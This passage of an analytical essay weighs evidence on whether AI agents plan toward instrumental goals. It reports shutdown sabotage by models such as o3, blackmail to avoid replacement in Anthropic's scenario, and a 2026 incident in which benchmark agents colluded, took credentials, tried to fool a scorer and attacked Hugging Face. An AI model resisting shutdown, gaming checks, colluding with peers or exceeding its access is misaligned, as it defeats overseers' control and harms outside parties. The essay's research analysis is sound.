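| Days the agent searches | Days it cares about | Earns the money | Prevents the shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 15 | No | Yes |
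| 15 | 25 | No | Yes |
| 25 | 15 | No | Yes |
| 25 | 25 | Yes | Yes |

If all four groups earned the money, a convergent drive would explain the result better than planning would. If only the last group earned it, and only when money could help with their goals, that would be strong evidence for planning.

Nobody trains commercial agents this neatly, so several explanations usually compete. Each suggests a change that should make the behaviour stop or become much rarer:

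| Explanation | Change that should stop the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Planning from an odd goal | Make the resource useless for that goal |
| A habit from training | Retrain the agent without rewarding the habit |
| Imitation of text about AI | Make the situation look nothing like a story about AI |
| Confusion about what is permitted | State the rules clearly |

These changes don't always distinguish between the explanations, because clear rules would stop both a confused agent and a planner that knew exactly how a shutdown would hurt its goal but cared more about obeying.

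### Asking models what they would do

The easiest tests to run describe a situation to a language model and ask how it would respond. *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) used such a test to examine whether reinforcement learning makes models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. It compared models trained directly for success, such as OpenAI's o1, with models trained on people's ratings of their answers. In one reported case, a model whose task was to make money pursued self-replication.

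*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) studies the same question in checkpoints (saved versions) of the open model OLMo-3. RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, rewards a model for results that a program can check, such as a correct maths answer. A second language model scores each response from 0, for no sign of instrumental convergence, to 1, for a clear case. It is instructed to look for unrequested behaviour that serves the assigned goal, such as self-preservation, resource acquisition or deception. In one scenario, the model being tested helps organize a climate conference and has to make its impact on climate action as positive as possible.

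Comparing checkpoints of one model is a better design than comparing different models, which differ in much more than their use of reinforcement learning. But both designs fall well short of a clean test, because researchers assign the agents ordinary goals, and more reinforcement learning may change planning ability, horizon and knowledge together.

A model also gives up no time and doesn't put its task at risk when it only writes that it would, for example, copy itself. Imitation is especially hard to rule out here because people have written a great deal about what an AI would do in such situations.

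### Shutdown in the middle of a maths task

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour. The researchers gave models a series of maths problems to solve in a simulated computer environment. Partway through, a message said that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown.

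OpenAI's o3 frequently sabotaged attempts to shut it down, sometimes even when it had been instructed to allow shutdown. Other models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, also resisted, but less often.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes this kind of resistance as one proxy that researchers use for power-seeking. Another is whether a model cheats to win. In one experiment, agents playing chess against a very strong program occasionally altered the board in their favour, especially when told in the prompt that they couldn't win by normal play.

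#### Were the instructions ambiguous?

Researchers at Google DeepMind suspected that the models were unsure whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. They built a similar environment and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro in it 1,000 times under each of several conditions. They counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately requested the next problem, so a run in which it first tried to save its answers counted as noncompliant.

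| What the model knew | Complied immediately |
|---|---|
| Nothing about a shutdown until the message came | 7% |
| A shutdown might come, and it should allow it | 84% |
| Allowing the shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it after the machine wipes it | 100% |
| The shutdown comes only after it has submitted its answers | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time, in 500 attempts each, when the rules were clear or the task was already complete.

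The model's written reasoning supports the ambiguity explanation. Among the cases where Gemini had no advance warning and failed to comply, 33% included doubts about whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. Failures were less common after a warning, but 89% of them included such doubts. Another copy of Gemini classified the reasoning, and people checked a sample.

The researchers conclude that this environment reveals little about self-preservation, because the models' behaviour depends heavily on the wording. They don't claim that models have no preference for staying on. Even 1,000 compliant attempts in a row are statistically compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%, and the rate could be higher in a different environment.

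Palisade's researchers also tested clearer instructions, changing their wording and their position in the prompt. Compliance rose a lot, but some resistance remained. The DeepMind team then tried Palisade's wording in its own environment and found it less effective than the wording DeepMind had used. BlueDot, an organisation that runs AI safety courses, published a one-week replication that leaves open whether resistance would return under clear instructions if the stakes were higher or the shutdown looked like a system fault.

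#### What ambiguity doesn't explain

The ambiguity explanation is compatible with planning. Suppose finishing the task is worth 1 unit to a model, while obeying the shutdown message is worth 0.5 units when the rules are vague and 5 when they are clear. The model will resist only when the rules are vague, but in both cases it can predict that a shutdown would prevent it from finishing. In an online discussion, a critic of the DeepMind analysis similarly suggested that models recognize that avoiding shutdown would help them but give more weight to explicit instructions.

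The condition where the shutdown came after the task is more informative. A model with a drive to stay on would have had much the same reason to resist, yet all three models always complied. A planner that valued only finishing the task would have had no reason to stay on afterward, like the milk agent after its delivery. This result is evidence against a strong drive to stay on, but it is consistent with both planning and confusion.

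One of the DeepMind researchers distinguishes between protecting a task that a model has just received and seeking self-preservation in general. If the goal comes from the prompt, developers can add a rule that shutdown takes priority. A goal that the model brings to every conversation would be much harder to control with such a rule. The critic thinks this difference matters less for the overall risk, because a model could conclude in each new conversation that staying on helps with its current task.

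The difference matters a great deal because the argument about odd proxies concerns goals that come from training. Palisade's experiment tested whether models would act to avoid shutdown, but it gave every model an ordinary assigned goal and didn't vary planning and horizon separately. Another participant in the discussion suggested instilling a goal through further training and then seeing whether the model resists a shutdown that would conflict with that goal. This would be much closer to a clean test. One of the DeepMind researchers expected more resistance in that case, but this was only a prediction.

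#### Models without an assigned goal

In an experiment by Anthropic, models working for a fictional company learned that another model was about to replace them. They also learned that the executive responsible was having an affair, which they could use to blackmail him. Most of the models did so even when the researchers gave them no explicit goal and told them that the replacement shared their goals.

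This is harder to explain as protecting an assigned task. Bostrom's point about copies implies that an agent has little reason to save itself if it trusts its replacement to pursue the same goal. Some models, however, wrote that they couldn't verify the claim about the replacement. Others wrote that self-preservation was critical or made up rules that permitted it. Anthropic's researchers suspected a mixture of a desire for self-preservation, bad reasoning about the company's interests and distrust of the set-up.

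Imitation seems at least as plausible an explanation here as in the maths experiment, since a scenario in which an AI discovers both a plot to replace it and a compromising secret resembles a thriller. The experiment also didn't identify any odd goal that the models might have been protecting, so it can't show that they were planning to achieve one.

Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* groups such findings with cases in which models protected other models from shutdown, often without an explicit incentive. A planner has reason to protect another model if that model will help with its goal. Otherwise, the protection suggests that the model values its peers or is acting out a learned pattern. The same question arises in the Hugging Face incident, where agents gave up their own chances in order to help one another.

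### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through a specified weakness and retrieve data as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another and from the internet. About 1,200 of them found a message board that some of the agents had improvised, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face.

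The most detailed account of their reasoning is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files. This was far too much to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse it. METR warns that these analysis agents made mistakes and often adopted the perspective of the agents they were studying.

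#### What the agents were after

Many of the agents had an impossible task, because the specified weakness didn't allow a break-in. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. We would expect this from Carlsmith's framework, since an agent has more reason to try something illegitimate when its ordinary option is bad.

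Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the required data without the break-in they had been told to carry out. But they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for using the wrong method. They started looking for ways to fool the scorer, and some thought Hugging Face might hold useful information about it.

METR judged that understanding the scorer, not stealing answers, seemed to be the main motive for the attack. An AI analysis tagged the reasons that appeared in the transcripts of 100 agents that joined around the peak hour:

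| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials more broadly | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping their peers | 21 |

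An agent could have several reasons, and METR's investigators didn't have time to check the tags carefully. The reasons an agent writes down may also differ from what caused its behaviour.

If the tags are roughly right, a narrow aim led these agents to seek general means. They obtained internet access and other people's credentials, divided up work and built shared tools. These means became useful within a few days, so the agents didn't need to care about the distant future. A goal that ends with a test score may therefore offer little protection when an agent has several days to pursue it.

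The agents' planning was also poor in some respects. OpenAI hadn't set up the check they were trying to get around, so they could have passed by submitting the data they already had. METR found that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help. One of the attack's main coordinators reasoned that old records might contain something new, and that it had plenty of time left and could help others. The coordinator resembled the planner in the earlier example, which rates a second lamp highly without calculating what the lamp will add. It had a rough expectation that access is useful, which may have come from general knowledge or from what training rewarded.

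#### Giving up their own runs

The agents seem to have valued staying in operation mainly as a means. One of them prepared an experiment that would reveal information about the scorer after it finished. The agent estimated that the experiment would help in fewer than 5% of cases but might have more than a 20% chance of making it fail. It cancelled the experiment minutes before submitting its work because the benefit was too small to justify the risk. Premise 4 requires this comparison.

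Agents that expected to fail anyway often chose differently. One still had a great deal of time left but believed the scorer would disqualify it. Other agents urged it to end its run so they could learn from the result, and it eventually agreed, reasoning: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

Several agents crashed or disabled themselves in experiments like this. Agents with a strong survival drive should have been harder to persuade. One agent did show some reluctance, trying to delay its promised experiment and describing a gut feeling against throwing away its remaining time, but it seems to have decided to go ahead. The agent that started the main message board passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and much more time, which also fits Bostrom's point about copies.

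The incident is weaker evidence about how the agents would respond to people trying to shut them down, because METR's investigation covered events up to July 13 and OpenAI didn't start containing the activity until July 20. Some agents backed up their notes in case their environment reset, but those notes also helped them complete their task.

#### Did they know it was off limits?

Early reports suggested that the agents might not have understood what they were doing. Fortune (2026) wrote in July that they may not have thought of the work as cheating. A Hugging Face employee told the magazine that the agent he had studied wasn't trying to break things and seemed to be mapping out what it could do.

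The later evidence counts against confusion as the main explanation. The instructions made clear that agents should use only the specified weakness. In the 10 to 30 transcripts that METR's AI analysts checked for this, agents often acknowledged that their behaviour was unintended, and none concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One agent wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

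The agents had some inhibitions, but these rarely had much effect. One agent refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another asked on the message board whether it could email the owner of a dataset, and a third vetoed this as social engineering, although it had helped make the attack possible. Objecting to one route did little to stop the agents from taking others, as in the nearest unblocked neighbor problem. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting people, and none of them alerted anyone.

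Some agents may still have been confused about who had authority. Agents on the board received assignments from one another and may have taken these as instructions. A few treated the board as able to give or refuse permission. This could help explain why some joined so readily, but not why agents began looking for ways to cheat before the board existed.

#### Habits from training

The most directly supported explanation is that training had reinforced similar behaviour. METR's investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose, but OpenAI reviewed past training runs and found several relevant patterns.

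In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It got access to the original, copied it and received a reward. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the interface had no way to set one. The agent explored its environment, gained far more control over the computer than it needed, changed the time and also received a reward.

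Such out-of-bounds probing became more common during one training run that contributed to the internal research model behind most of the attack. Unauthorised communication between agents didn't become much more common overall, but the more serious kinds, such as sharing data they shouldn't, rose sharply. Agents had been leaving requests for one another since May. In one of these earlier training runs, an agent couldn't find a file it needed, so it used someone else's exposed Hugging Face credential to search for it.

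So looking beyond the task, and even looking on Hugging Face, wasn't entirely new to the model. But a rising rate in one run doesn't show that the rewards caused the increase. The model was presumably becoming more capable at the same time, and a more capable planner might find more ways out regardless. A comparison run without those rewards would help separate the two explanations. METR also mentions that other companies' agents have improvised message boards, which suggests that the cause may not be specific to OpenAI's training.

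Both habit and planning could easily have played a part. Training may have taught the agents to look for another way whenever a task was blocked, and they may then have planned how to use what they found. A fixed habit could hardly have produced the attack, which involved new discoveries and several days of coordination. But joining it sometimes took very little thought. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined quickly.

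The tendency depended strongly on context. OpenAI later measured how often a model tried to compromise outside systems during ExploitGym tests. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and software OpenAI uses for customers could cut this to less than 1% of the rate under the lighter instructions it uses for research. This fits a trained habit that appears only in some settings, but it also fits a planner that gives more weight to rules when its instructions emphasize them.

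#### Copying stories, or one another

Language models learn from human writing, including stories about AI systems that join forces and escape. The agents' reasoning sometimes sounds like such a story. They expressed excitement at finding one another, called themselves a collective and discussed sacrifice and permanent death. Such stories could have influenced what the agents did, but models can also use dramatic language to describe plans they would have made anyway.

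METR found that agents reasoned openly and often about getting past automated security checks and the scorer, but only rarely and weakly about avoiding detection by people. Its searches could have missed some cases. Still, this pattern fits an agent trying to pass a test better than one acting out a story about an escaping AI, which would probably try to hide from people.

The agents seem more likely to have copied one another. They adopted each other's ways of leaving messages, and one gave its peers' participation as a reason to continue. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official collaboration tool, and believes the unauthorised collaboration began when the models generalized from this training. Twenty-one of the 100 agents joined the attack partly to help their peers. If helping other agents had regularly accompanied reward in training, they might have come to value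 it even when it did not advance their own task.

#### Was passing the test a proxy goal?

The agents' interest in passing may have been a proxy goal. OpenAI wanted to learn whether its models could break into software through particular weaknesses, and a pass was only a sign that they had. An agent with an impossible task could have reported this, which would have been useful to know. Instead, hundreds of agents tried to obtain a pass that would have given OpenAI no accurate information about their abilities. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes their actions as misaligned with the goals of the tasks.

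The agents may have valued a pass because passing had accompanied reward in training. If so, they had acquired a goal that their trainers didn't intend and pursued it by seeking access, credentials and help, which makes this the closest real case to the argument about planners. But they might instead have taken the goal from the task they were given. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to check whether the same agents sought a pass when nobody had asked for one, or when passing no longer led to anything they had been asked to achieve.

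Even the more favourable interpretation doesn't establish that different odd goals lead to the same means. The agents' tasks varied widely, but nearly all of the tagged agents were interested in the scorer, so a common obstacle could explain much of what they had in common. Agents with unrelated goals, such as keys, lights and sounds, would provide a much better test. METR's investigators also couldn't rerun the main model with one condition changed, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident.
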